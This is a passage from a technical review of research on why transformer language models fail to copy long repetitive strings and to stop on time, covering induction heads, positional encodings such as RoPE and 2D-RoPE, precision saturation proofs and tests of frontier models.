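2. In the second run, they put some of the saved vectors back into the attention computation. Using the saved keys disabled the induction heads, which could no longer find a token by its predecessor. Using the saved values disabled the anti-induction heads, which could still find the right token but had no predecessor to copy.

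Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying and had little effect on copying in reverse. Disabling the anti-induction heads did the opposite. In the fine-tuned models, accuracy fell to zero on the affected task and did not change on the other. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations Olsson and colleagues had for their larger models.

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) found a related tendency in GPT-2 models to recall items from the input in their original order. This tendency disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads.

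The imbalance probably arises because models are pretrained to predict the next token. When a phrase recurs, the text that followed it earlier usually helps with this prediction, while the text that preceded it seldom does. Veitsman and colleagues propose that pretraining therefore produces more and stronger induction heads, but they did not check the training data.

These experiments used only unique copying, with source strings of 3 to 10 tokens. They account for the difference between forward and reverse copying, which the theory did not predict, but they don't explain the failures on repeated tokens and last occurrences.

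### Does pretraining leave the limits in place?

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities but does not overcome the limits on length generalization. Their fine-tuning results support that conclusion for GPT-2. The evidence for current models is much weaker, because they fine-tuned no models larger than GPT-2, and Llama and Qwen use RoPE, which the theorem doesn't cover. The RoPE models they trained from scratch mostly behaved as predicted, but had only two or four layers.

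Fine-tuning may also help less in other cases than it did with GPT-2's trouble on the leftward tasks. According to OpenTrain's summary of a 2026 paper, *The Position Curse*, language models that can find one fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens can still fail to return the last few items of a short list. Fine-tuning improved both forward and backward retrieval but left many errors. That task involves finding an item by its position in the list, so the result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-2, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models would respond to fine-tuning as GPT-2 did.

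A harder objection to answer is that the limit may not matter in practice if the training range is very large. If a model learned to copy repetitive strings of up to 100,000 tokens and failed only at 200,000, the theory would be right, but few users would notice the failure. Veitsman and colleagues leave this open, since they don't know what lengths their models' pretraining data covered.

The Lorem Ipsum errors, which occurred at only 500 tokens, suggest that a long context window doesn't ensure accurate copying, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 accept far longer inputs. The theory doesn't strictly predict errors at lengths covered in training, but a model that matches only a few recent tokens can fail even on a short string if it contains long enough repeated patterns. Training on a very large range of lengths would help with such strings only if the data included enough of them for the model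 to learn a better method.

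## Frontier models copying strings with repeated patterns

In June 2026, frontier models still failed to copy many strings of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens with repeated patterns. Wen and colleagues tested five such models and found that accuracy fell as strings got longer and, at a fixed length, more repetitive. They think the models mix matching by content with matching by position, and do neither reliably. Since a transformer can in principle copy these strings by position, they attribute the failure to training and to the positional encoding. A new encoding that arranges text in rows and columns prevented many of these failures in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

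### Binary strings and sensor readings

The main task is to copy a string made of only two symbols. Wen and colleagues generated such strings in three ways:

- In a uniform string, each token is equally likely to be either symbol.
- In an imbalanced string, one symbol is usually more common. The frontier models got strings with 95% a's and 5% b's, which consist of long runs of a's with an occasional b.
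- A recursive-flip string starts as one random token. Each round writes the current string twice with a random token in between, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010.

Recursive-flip strings are especially hard to copy by content. In a uniform string of 1,000 tokens, the last 23 or so tokens copied are nearly always enough to identify the right place to continue from. A recursive-flip string of 1,023 tokens consists of four copies of one 255-token block, separated by single random tokens. Half the time, those separating tokens are not all the same, so the same 255 tokens come before a 0 in one place and a 1 in another. Ten random choices determine the whole string, so the difficulty is not in remembering it.

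In the second task, the model acts as an assistant preparing data for a plot. It receives a comma-separated list of readings from a simulated device, such as a pendulum or a sawtooth scanner, and has to return them as a Python list. Each list has 200 to 500 values and exactly repeats a cycle of 2 to 10 values.

A program that matched the last ten values would get every reading right and could only make a mistake about when to stop, so the list task probably tests stopping more than finding the right value. Real sensor readings contain noise, which would make them easier to copy by matching content.

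### Testing five models in June 2026

A tokenizer may merge neighbouring digits into one token, so a model might not receive a binary string digit by digit. For the recursive-flip test, Wen and colleagues chose a way of writing the strings for each model that made every binary digit one token. In the imbalanced test, the letters a and b were single tokens for all five models.

| Model | Spelling of 0 and 1 | Reasoning setting |
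|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 000 and 111 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 000 and 111 | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 and 1 | Low |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 000 and 111 | Off |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 0 and 1 | Off |

The binary strings were 128 to 4,095 tokens long, with 50 strings in each of five length ranges. The list task used 50 lists at each of four lengths. A copy counted as correct only if every symbol or number matched, but the scoring ignored formatting differences in lists and letter strings.

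Every model's accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. Wen and colleagues report accuracy for each model and length only in graphs. With 50 strings per point, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The results come from models that answered with little or no reasoning, at least for the three whose settings are known. The limit on output length may also have caused some failures. In the imbalanced test, a model could write about four times as many tokens as the string contained. If hidden reasoning counted towards that limit, a model that reasoned at length could have run out of tokens before finishing its copy, which would have counted as a failure. This can't explain the failures of DeepSeek and Qwen, which had reasoning turned off. Frontier models released since June 2026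 may do better.

Poor prompting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens, and it still failed the copying tests. Many of the test strings were longer than the training strings or had a different structure, so the failure shows only that this training did not produce a general copying method. Qwen3-8B might still be able to learn one.

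### Varying repetition at a fixed length

To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues ran another test in which every string had 1,000 letters. They made each string by repeating a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 a's and b's, then flipping each letter with a fixed probability. At a flip rate of 2%, about 92% of four-letter blocks stay intact, compared with about 32% at a rate of 25%.

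GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more of the blocks survived, and this was true for every block length.

Matching by content predicts this result. When flips are rare, the same long stretch of regular pattern comes before an ordinary letter in many places and before a flipped letter in a few, so the stretch doesn't determine the next letter. Frequent flips make most stretches unique. Length can't explain the result. A shortage of memory can't either, because the models copied strings with 250 flipped letters better than strings with 20, which contain much less information. Random errors would be about equally common in both kinds of string, so they don't explain the difference.

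Exact-match scoring does not show what kind of mistake the models made. A model might have missed a flipped letter and continued the regular pattern, or written too many or too few blocks. Both mistakes become more likely as the string gets more regular.

The comparison supports the C-RASP[pos] theory's distinction between unique and repeated tokens, since repetition lowered accuracy at the same length. It doesn't directly test length generalization, because a thousand tokens is short compared with these models' training texts, although few of those texts are likely to consist of two alternating letters.

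### A mixture of content and position

Matching by content could also explain why accuracy fell with length, because a pattern can recur in more places in a longer string. The frontier results alone therefore don't show that the models also match by position. The evidence for matching by position comes from small transformers that Wen and colleagues trained from scratch on binary strings of 1 to 100 tokens.

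Models trained on uniform strings copied uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced ones, as expected if they had learned to match by content. After enough training on imbalanced strings, models copied all three kinds almost perfectly within the training range, so training on harder strings seems to have pushed them towards a better method. However, they did not generalize reliably to longer strings, whether they used RoPE, ALiBi, NoPE or a hybrid of RoPE and NoPE.

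To find out what that method was, the researchers examined the attention weights of a two-layer RoPE model on a 100-token string that it had copied incorrectly. They found three patterns:

- Many positions in the first layer attended to the marker tokens around the source string. A token could use its distance from a marker to work out its own index, so this fits matching by position.
- First-layer heads also attended to tokens a fixed distance back, as the previous-token head in an induction circuit does. This fits matching by content.
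- The second layer attended to the correct source token but also to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals.

On a string longer than any in training, the model's attention to the markers became patchy and then broke down. This would explain why its matching by position did not generalize.

The maps are consistent with a mixture, but they are weaker evidence than the experiments in which Veitsman and colleagues disabled induction heads, because Wen and colleagues did not remove either attention pattern to see whether copying got worse. They attribute the wrong attention in the second layer to similar stretches of text, but imbalanced strings are random and have no regular period. The even spacing of this attention may instead come from RoPE, since each of its rotations returns to the same angle at regular distances. A proof in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts,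 Provably* (Du, 2026) suggests that RoPE can be unreliable at distinguishing positions in long inputs.

Outside researchers cannot inspect the attention of closed models such as GPT-5.5 in this way, but retrieval tests suggest that frontier models are poor at using position. According to *The Position Curse*, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the wrong line when asked for the second-to-last line of a two-line code snippet.

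### What one and two layers can copy

Wen and colleagues also studied whether a transformer can copy by position. Their first theorem is that a one-layer transformer with a shift-invariant positional encoding cannot copy all binary strings of up to five tokens. An encoding is shift-invariant if position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, as in RoPE and ALiBi, or not at all, as in NoPE. The formal proof covers only a single attention head with no feed-forward network.

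The obstacle is that the distance to the source token depends on the string's length. Suppose three marker tokens separate the source from the copy. For a string of *n* tokens, the next token to copy is then *n* + 2 places back from the last token written, which is 5 places for a three-token string and 7 for a five-token string. If the last token written is a 0 in both cases, the head has the same query in both, so it cannot favour the token 5 places back for one string and the token 7 places back for the other.

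However, the printed proof has a gap. It compares the strings 100 and 001 after the model has copied two tokens, and assumes that the inputs differ only in the first and third source tokens. The first copied token also differs, and its effect on the output could remove the contradiction. Adding strings of six tokens repairs the argument, because that copied token would then have to cancel two different amounts at once. The theorem therefore holds with a limit of six tokens instead of five.

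Two layers are enough to copy by position. The second theorem describes a transformer with RoPE in the first layer and no positional encoding in the second:

1. In the first layer, each source token divides its attention between two markers just before the string. RoPE makes the division depend on the distance to the markers, so it encodes the token's index.
2. Each position in the copy does the same with two markers just before the copy. These have higher scores than the earlier pair, so they get nearly all the attention.
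3. In the second layer, the position that has to produce token *k* finds the source token whose attention was divided in the same way, which is source token *k*.

This method doesn't depend on which symbols the string contains, so repetition does no harm. The length it can handle depends on the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size. With a norm of at most $\rho$, the model can copy every string of up to

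$$\frac{\rho^2}{1000\log\rho}$$

tokens. At a norm of 10,000, about the smallest that the theorem covers, the limit is roughly 10,900 tokens.

Frontier models have far more than two layers, and the longest test strings had only 4,095 tokens. In theory, then, some setting of the weights would copy these strings by position, so Wen and colleagues consider training the more likely cause of the failures. They don't explain why training deeper RoPE models doesn't produce such weights.

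Numerical precision may still be an obstacle. In the construction for 10,900 tokens, the values that distinguish neighbouring positions differ by less than 0.0001, but bfloat16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. A real model might avoid this problem by spreading position information over many dimensions.

The second theorem doesn't contradict the C-RASP[pos] impossibility proof, which concerns a single program for all lengths. The theorem's construction sets the model's weights and one of its RoPE rotation speeds for a chosen maximum length, so longer strings need a different model.

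### Text in rows and columns

If the distance to the source token is the problem, numbering tokens differently could solve it. Wen and colleagues propose 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row number and a column number. Every line break starts a new row and resets the column to zero. Half of each attention head's dimensions rotate according to the row and the other half according to the column.

In this example, the model is copying 011 and has written the first two tokens:

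| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | Input | : | 0 | 1 | 1 | Line break |
| Row 1 | Output | : | 0 | 1 | ? | |

The last token written is in row 1, column 3. The token to copy next is in row 0, column 4, one row up and one column to the right. This offset is the same at every step and for a string of any length. A different prompt might shift the columns by a different amount, but the shift would still not depend on the string's length.

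Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer 2D-RoPE model can copy every binary string up to a length that grows as a power of the norm of its weights. They also proved that, with high probability over randomly chosen rotation speeds, the best weights for strings of up to *L* tokens also copy strings of length up to a much higher power of *L*. The second proof assumes that training finds the best weights, which is not guaranteed in practice.

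The experimental results matched the theory. After training on strings of up to 100 tokens, one-layer models with 2D-RoPE copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. Twelve-layer models did so at up to 100 times the training length, while models with the standard encodings did much worse.

The smaller model may have generalized further because a one-layer model can't learn an induction head, which matches by content and needs at least two layers.

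### Pretraining with 2D-RoPE

A model trained only to copy has no other use for its positional encoding, so Wen and colleagues also pretrained ordinary language models on web text. They used the design of Qwen3 and changed only the encoding. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 copying examples with imbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. These are the percentages of imbalanced strings that the models copied perfectly:

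| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Encoding | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | RoPE | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730 million | 15 billion | RoPE | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 730 million | 15 billion | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 730 million | 100 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
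| 730 million | 100 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 96.3 | 72.8 | 15.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

Models with RoPE copied almost perfectly within the training range but failed on most strings at twice the training length. The largest 2D-RoPE model still copied most strings at eight times the training length. The RoPE and 2D-RoPE models in each pair had the same training, so the encoding very likely caused the difference. The 12-layer models trained only to copy generalized much further, to a hundred times the training length.

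The models also had to copy recursive-flip strings, which were not in the fine-tuning data. At 1,000 tokens, the RoPE models copied fewer than 25% of them, although they copied at least 97% of imbalanced strings of the same length. A string's structure alone can therefore make a RoPE model fail, even at a length within its training range. The 2D-RoPE models did much better on the recursive-flip strings.

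The size of 2D-RoPE's advantage over RoPE at greater lengths is unclear because two tables in the paper conflict. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at 8,000 tokens, accuracy is 87.3% in one table and 1.8% in the other. Many figures from the first table reappear in the second next to a different model size, so some rows are probably out of place. 2D-RoPE beats RoPE at every model size in both tables, but the tables differ on whether larger models generalize further.

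The new encoding had little effect on other abilities. The largest 2D-RoPE model averaged 46.8% on a set of common-sense and knowledge tests, compared with 45.9% for RoPE, while the smallest scored one percentage point lower than the RoPE model of the same size. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, Wen and colleagues report gains in needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find a fact hidden in a long text.

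On the Python-list task, a 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE generalized perfectly to lists three times as long as those in its fine-tuning data. A fine-tuned 2D-RoPE model also outperformed all the frontier models on this task, but the comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it had trained on the task, while the frontier models had only a prompt.

### When there are no line breaks

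The row-and-column method depends on a line break between the source and the copy. When Wen and colleagues separated them with an asterisk instead, the whole input was effectively one long row, so 2D-RoPE worked much like ordinary RoPE and showed little or no length generalization.

Many line breaks could also cause trouble. When a model copies a 200-line document, each token's source is about 200 rows up, and in a 300-line document it is about 300 rows up. The distance in rows therefore depends on the length of the source again. The binary strings and sensor lists each fit on one line, so copying them did not test this.

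Auto-2D-RoPE addresses the first problem by learning where rows begin. At each token, every layer computes two numbers between 0 and 1, *u* and *v*, from the token's vector. It then updates the column and row as follows:

$$\text{column}\leftarrow u\cdot\text{column}+v,\qquad \text{row}\leftarrow\text{row}+(1-u)$$

If *u* and *v* are both close to 1, the next token is one column further along in the same row. If both are close to 0, the column resets and a new row begins. The model can therefore learn to treat an asterisk, or any other token, as the end of a row.

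Auto-2D-RoPE models did generalize to longer strings when asterisks served as separators. Wen and colleagues have not yet scaled the method up to training practical language models.

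## Copying long runs of one character and stopping on time

In tests of frontier models, Guo and colleagues asked the 2026 model Qwen3.5 to copy 300 b's, and it wrote 79,984 characters. They also proved that certain transformers that compute at low precision either make a mistake before finishing a long run of one letter or never stop. The proof doesn't cover RoPE or the way GPUs usually add numbers, so it probably doesn't explain Qwen3.5's reply. A small model with a different way of representing position copied runs of up to 5,000 letters almost perfectly.

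### Stopping as a counting problem

The only difficulty in copying a run of 300 b's is knowing when to stop. The most recent tokens are the same after 299 b's as after 300, so matching by content can't help.

Counting can. This C-RASP program compares the number of b's before and after the marker that calls for the copy:

```
copying(i) = (number of j <= i with token(j) = COPY) >= 1

source(i)  = number of j <= i with token(j) = b and not copying(j)

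copied(i)  = number of j <= i with token(j) = b and copying(j)

stop(i)    = source(i) <= copied(i)
```

The program uses no positional operations, so the theorem of Huang and colleagues implies that their idealized learner should generalize to longer runs even with NoPE, although it can't do so for arbitrary strings.

A single attention head could compare the number of source letters with the number copied. It would give every b the same attention weight, with a value of +1 for source letters and −1 for copied ones, so that the average reaches zero when the copy is complete. One letter earlier, the average for a 300-letter source is 1/599, or about 0.0017. If a small error in the weights gave source letters a value of 1.01, the average would not reach zero until 303 letters had been copied. The arithmetic also has to preserve small differences between large totals.

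### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) argued earlier, in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, that such differences disappear. They compared a long sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. When a model copies a run, these are its inputs at the last copying step and at the stopping step. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's final vectors for the two inputs become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, which they call representational collapse.

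The proof compares the last position of each input, layer by layer:

- Both positions hold the same token, so they start with the same vector.
- The longer input has one more token to average over, but no single token's weight matters much in a long sequence, because the attention scores are bounded.
- The earlier tokens are one step further away. The proof assumes that the effect of position fades to zero with distance, so this shift hardly changes the weights of distant tokens.

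The next layer therefore starts from nearly equal vectors, and the same reasoning applies again.

Rounding can then remove the remaining difference. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a start marker and a run of b's. The marker's weight is 0.003300 with 302 b's and 0.003289 with 303. In bfloat16, both round to 0.003296.

The assumption about distance is the weak point for current models. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that RoPE may not satisfy it, because earlier claims that RoPE's effect decays with distance relied on special conditions. They leave a precise analysis of RoPE to future work.

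They measured the collapse in Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, by asking it to count the ones in two runs that differed by a single 1. At around 50 digits, the difference between the final vectors was close to the limit of numerical precision. The vectors stayed distinct at greater lengths when the digits varied. Adding a comma after every third digit kept them well separated in a copying prompt.

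They also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a sequence of ones ending in a single 0. It began to answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did better when the 0 came first, or when the prompt warned that the digit might not be a 1. When asked to count a run of ones, it answered 100 far more often than any other number, which suggests that it was estimating. None of these tests measured whether the model could copy a complete sequence. Attention dilution might also explain why it missed one 0 among hundreds of ones.

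### A related limit that covers RoPE

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result without assuming that position fades. RoPE changes how much attention each token gets but not its value vector. In the first layer, every b has the same value vector, so any weighted average of them is that same vector. The rest of the prompt affects the output only through its share of the attention, which approaches zero as the run grows. The final vector therefore approaches the one the model would produce for a single b on its own.

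This theorem applies when the prompt stays fixed while the run grows. In copying, the prompt contains the source, which is as long as the finished copy, so the theorem doesn't directly rule out stopping on time.

Yona and colleagues also found that repetition disrupts language models in practice. These models tend to give their first token a very large share of attention, and neurons in an early layer mark that token to receive it. After enough repetitions, the same neurons respond to the repeated tokens too. This took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models then tended to drift into unrelated text, which is a different error from writing too many b's.

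### When a running total stops growing

Guo and colleagues proved a stronger result for a narrower class of models. Once a run exceeds a length they calculate, adding another b does not change these models' next-token scores at all.

The proof depends on a rounding effect. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, so a running total of ones stops at 256. A 32-bit floating-point total stops at $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) for the same reason.

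Softmax attention needs two totals of this kind, one for the exponentials of the scores and one for the values weighted by them. Guo and colleagues assume that the model adds from left to right and rounds after every step. They also assume that position affects the model only through a penalty on the attention score, which depends on distance and becomes constant beyond some point. For a position far into a run of b's, the input then has three parts:

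| Part of the input | Effect of one more b |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the start of the run | None, because these tokens are already so far away that the penalty is constant |
| The middle of the run | One more contribution, identical to its neighbours |
| The nearest tokens | None, because the same vectors occur at the same distances |

With $p$ bits of precision, the totals stop changing after at most $2^p$ identical contributions. All later positions in the run then leave the layer with identical vectors, so the next layer also receives a long stretch of identical inputs. By repeating this argument for all $D$ layers, Guo and colleagues show that the next-token scores are the same for every run of at least

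$$\kappa=\sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\left(n_\ell+2^p\right)$$

tokens, where $n_\ell$ is the distance at which the penalties in layer $\ell$ have become constant. This is their saturation lemma. The width of the network doesn't appear in the formula, so a wider network has the same limit.

### Err early or never stop

The impossibility theorem follows almost immediately. Suppose the source has $L$ b's, where $L > \kappa$. The model should write a b after copying $L-1$ letters and stop after copying $L$, but its scores are identical at both points. If it copies all $L$ letters correctly, it therefore keeps writing b's until its context window is full. Otherwise, it makes a mistake before the copy is complete.

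Guo and colleagues state the theorem for a series of models whose maximum length $N$ grows. If $D \times 2^p$ grows more slowly than $N$, then every model with large enough $N$ fails on all runs of length between $N/3$ and $N/2$.

| Encoding | Covered by the theorem? |
|---|---|
| NoPE | Yes |
| Hard-ALiBi with limited windows | Yes |
| ALiBi, if the model computes the penalty by repeated addition | Yes, because rounding eventually stops the penalty from growing |
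| ALiBi, if the model multiplies the slope by the distance | No, because the penalty keeps growing |
| RoPE | No |
| Absolute encodings | No |

RoPE can avoid the problem, because the two-layer construction by Wen and colleagues copies every binary string up to its maximum length, including runs of a single character.

The guaranteed threshold is high, at 393,216 tokens (6 × 65,536) for a six-layer NoPE model that computes entirely in 16 bits. A real running total can stop growing much sooner, as the sum of ones does at 256. The counting head described above would count a source of 300 b's as 256, count back down as it copied, and stop after 256 letters. Rounding can therefore cause early stopping as well as overruns.

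### How GPUs add

GPUs usually sum at higher precision than the proof's low-precision examples do, and in a different order. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes a common way of computing attention that processes the input in blocks and rescales the partial results. *BAPS* (2026) reports that this method keeps its totals in 32 bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the GPU's matrix units combine groups of products in a single instruction, then add the groups one after another in 32 bits. Other sums add numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs until one total remains. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the order can also vary with the size of the input, the software version and the chip.

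These differences matter a great deal when a head has to add up a run of ones:

| Method | Total for 300 ones | For 301 | For 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, left to right | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| bfloat16, in blocks of 100 | 300 | 300 | 302 |
| 32-bit, any order | 300 | 301 | 302 |

With 16-bit blocks, the head can't distinguish 300 from 301, so the copy might be a letter too long or too short. But the head's total keeps growing, so the copy wouldn't continue for tens of thousands of letters. With 32-bit totals, the head could count runs of millions of letters exactly. Guo and colleagues note more generally that attention can keep carrying information about length if the additions are exact. They leave open whether their proof extends to other ways of adding.

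Rounding may still cause errors elsewhere. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), Nvidia's Ampere chips add products with extra internal precision, then convert the sum to the less precise output format. That conversion can make two nearly equal vectors identical, as in representational collapse. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) finds that the results of two ways of computing the same attention differ more on longer inputs and at lower precision. Some chips also use reduced precision for the totals when they multiply 8-bit numbers, which is closer to what the proof assumes.

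### Frontier models on runs of up to 3,000 letters

Guo and colleagues tested four families of frontier models on strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were made of blocks that each repeated one letter, with an average block length of 101, and some repeated a single letter throughout. Each model copied 50 strings of each kind at each length.

| Model | Reasoning settings |
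|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Off |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low and medium |
| GPT-5.5 | Off and medium |

The prompt told the models to output only the string. The scoring ignored spaces and quotation marks, and used the line closest to the right length if a reply had several lines of letters.

Accuracy was nearly perfect on random strings but fell on long repetitive ones. Some copies were far too long and others stopped early. Qwen3.5 also gave 112 empty replies: 69 on the 250 single-letter strings, 43 on the 250 block strings and none on random strings. Guo and colleagues count these as copying failures, but losing count alone would not explain an empty reply.

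The 79,984-character reply looks more like the endless copying in the theorem. The models could write at most 20,000 tokens. If Qwen's tokens held four b's each, the reply took 19,996 tokens, so it probably ended only because it reached the limit.

Tokenization makes saturation an unlikely cause, though. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits 300 b's into 75 tokens of four b's each, and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens plus one token of two b's. If Qwen's tokenizer works similarly, the source and a complete copy together contain only about 150 repeated tokens, too few to stall even a bfloat16 total of ones added from left to right.

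The tokenizer also usually splits a run into fewer tokens than a random string with the same number of letters, so length in tokens can't explain why runs are harder. For a 302-letter run, the short final token is a clue to where the source ends, but the model still has to determine when to write it.

Another possible cause is that repetition makes further repetition more likely. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measures the odds that language models assign to a repeated sentence continuing. These odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions, and after 200 they ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B to tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B. A model that learned this tendency from ordinary text might keep writing b's even if its internal vectors still contained the correct count. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on the copying task.

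### Does reasoning help?

A model that reasons before answering could split the run into groups or number the letters, adding landmarks that a plain run lacks. But to do this accurately, it first has to read or copy the run correctly in its reasoning.

Guo and colleagues plotted accuracy separately for each of the two reasoning settings of GPT-5.5 and Gemini but did not analyse the difference, so the size of any benefit is unclear. The three failed replies they print all come from Qwen3.5 with reasoning off.

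In older counting tests, Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to reason step by step, and some prompts included worked examples that divided a sum of ones into groups of five. Its accuracy still fell quickly as the sequences got longer. Current reasoning models have much more training in this kind of reasoning, so the result may not apply to them.

### Five encodings near the training limit

To study the failures under controlled conditions, Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers from scratch on strings of 1 to 2,000 letters. Of the training strings, 80% consisted of single-letter blocks of varying average length, 10% were random and 10% contained only one letter. These are the percentages of strings that the models copied perfectly at 1,993 letters, averaged over three runs:

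| Encoding | Random | Blocks averaging 101 letters | One letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 75.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| RoPE | 97.2 | 80.9 | 25.7 |
| ALiBi | 99.7 | 92.7 | 12.2 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100.0 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Sinusoidal (absolute) | 96.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Guo and colleagues gave the models the correct preceding letters at every step instead of the models' own output. This does not inflate the scores, because a model that always picks its top-scoring token copies a string perfectly only if it gets all of these predictions right.

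All five encodings did badly on single-letter strings, even though the test length was within the training range. The theorem can't explain all of these failures, because it doesn't cover RoPE, absolute encodings or the directly computed ALiBi used here. It does cover NoPE and Hard-ALiBi, but these models were far below the threshold for its guarantee and ran on GPUs that don't add numbers the way the proof assumes. The C-RASP theory doesn't predict the failures either, because a C-RASP program can handle runs by counting.

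RoPE and ALiBi did much better on blocks than on a single letter, probably because each change of letter provides a landmark. The RoPE result also varied widely between training runs. The mean and spread imply that one run scored about 68% and the other two averaged about 5%. A RoPE model can therefore learn to stop correctly on many inputs of this length, but training did not produce this reliably.

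The training signal for stopping is weak because, with an average source length of 1,000 letters, only about one prediction in a thousand is an end marker. On a string of one repeated letter, a model that always repeats the letter and never stops gets every prediction right except the end marker.

### Writing position into the values

Guo and colleagues propose a change that makes stopping much easier. With RoPE, position affects only how much attention each token gets. They instead rotate each value vector by an angle proportional to its token's position, and rotate the head's output back by an angle proportional to the query's position. If the head attends only to a marker, its output is the marker's value rotated by an angle that depends on the distance between the marker and the query. Later layers can use this distance directly.

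A rotation with a period of 5 returns to the same angle every five positions, so it records the remainder when the distance is divided by 5. The trained model has four heads, with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the four remainders together uniquely identify any distance below 5,005 (5 × 7 × 11 × 13).

In a source of 300 b's, the end-of-input marker is 301 places after the start marker. The remainders near the end are:

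| Distance from the marker | ÷ 5 | ÷ 7 | ÷ 11 | ÷ 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 301 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The first layer measures each letter's distance from the start marker in the source and from the copy marker in the copy. The second layer adds one to each remainder of the last written letter's distance and matches the result to a position in the source. After 299 letters, the match is the 300th b. After 300, it is the end-of-input marker, so the model stops. The same method works for any string, however repetitive.

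Short periods make angles easy to tell apart after rounding. With a period of 13, neighbouring positions differ by about 28 degrees, but with a period of 5,005 they would differ by only 0.07 degrees. Guo and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for any maximum length, with precision and width that grow very slowly as that length increases. The first eight primes, for example, multiply to about 9.7 million. The proof assumes that each position has access to its exact remainders, which simple counters can supply.

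### Accuracy up to 5,000 letters

The model Guo and colleagues trained has only two layers and uses simulated 8-bit arithmetic in its linear operations. It trained on strings of up to 2,000 letters, like the other models, and learned to copy much longer ones:

| Strings | Up to 2,000 letters | 2,008 to 5,000 | 5,008 | 5,008 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 98.0% | 0.35% | Below 0.001% |
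| Blocks averaging 101 letters | 100% | 99.6% | 25.0% | Below 0.1% |
| One letter | 100% | 99.8% | 55.6% | 18.7% |

The sudden drop just past 5,005 is strong evidence that the model relies on the remainders. In a string of 5,008 b's, the end-of-input marker is 5,009 places from the start, so it has the same remainders as the fourth b. The model may therefore stop after three letters, or write another b when it should stop. Confusing one b with another doesn't change the output, which may be why scores fell less on single-letter strings. At 5,008 letters, those scores ranged from 3% to 91% across the three runs.

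This model also trained for more steps than the five standard ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. A closer control kept the two layers, the periods and the training data but rotated the queries and keys instead of the values. It trained for even longer but copied no string of 2,000 letters perfectly. On single-letter strings, it predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end marker in the right place.

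Guo and colleagues point out that this resembles the overruns of frontier models. However, the control seems not to have learned to copy at all. It got 99.0% of the letters right in block strings and 5.2% in random ones, while a model that only repeated the last letter would score about 99.0% and 3.8%. The control's failure to stop is therefore weak evidence about models that can copy. Still, with these four periods, training succeeded when the rotations acted on the values and failed when they acted on the queries and keys.

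Guo and colleagues have not yet tested whether models trained with both RoPE and value rotation copy well, or whether the rotations interfere with tasks that depend on the meaning stored in the values.

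## Finding one document among thousands: attention dilution

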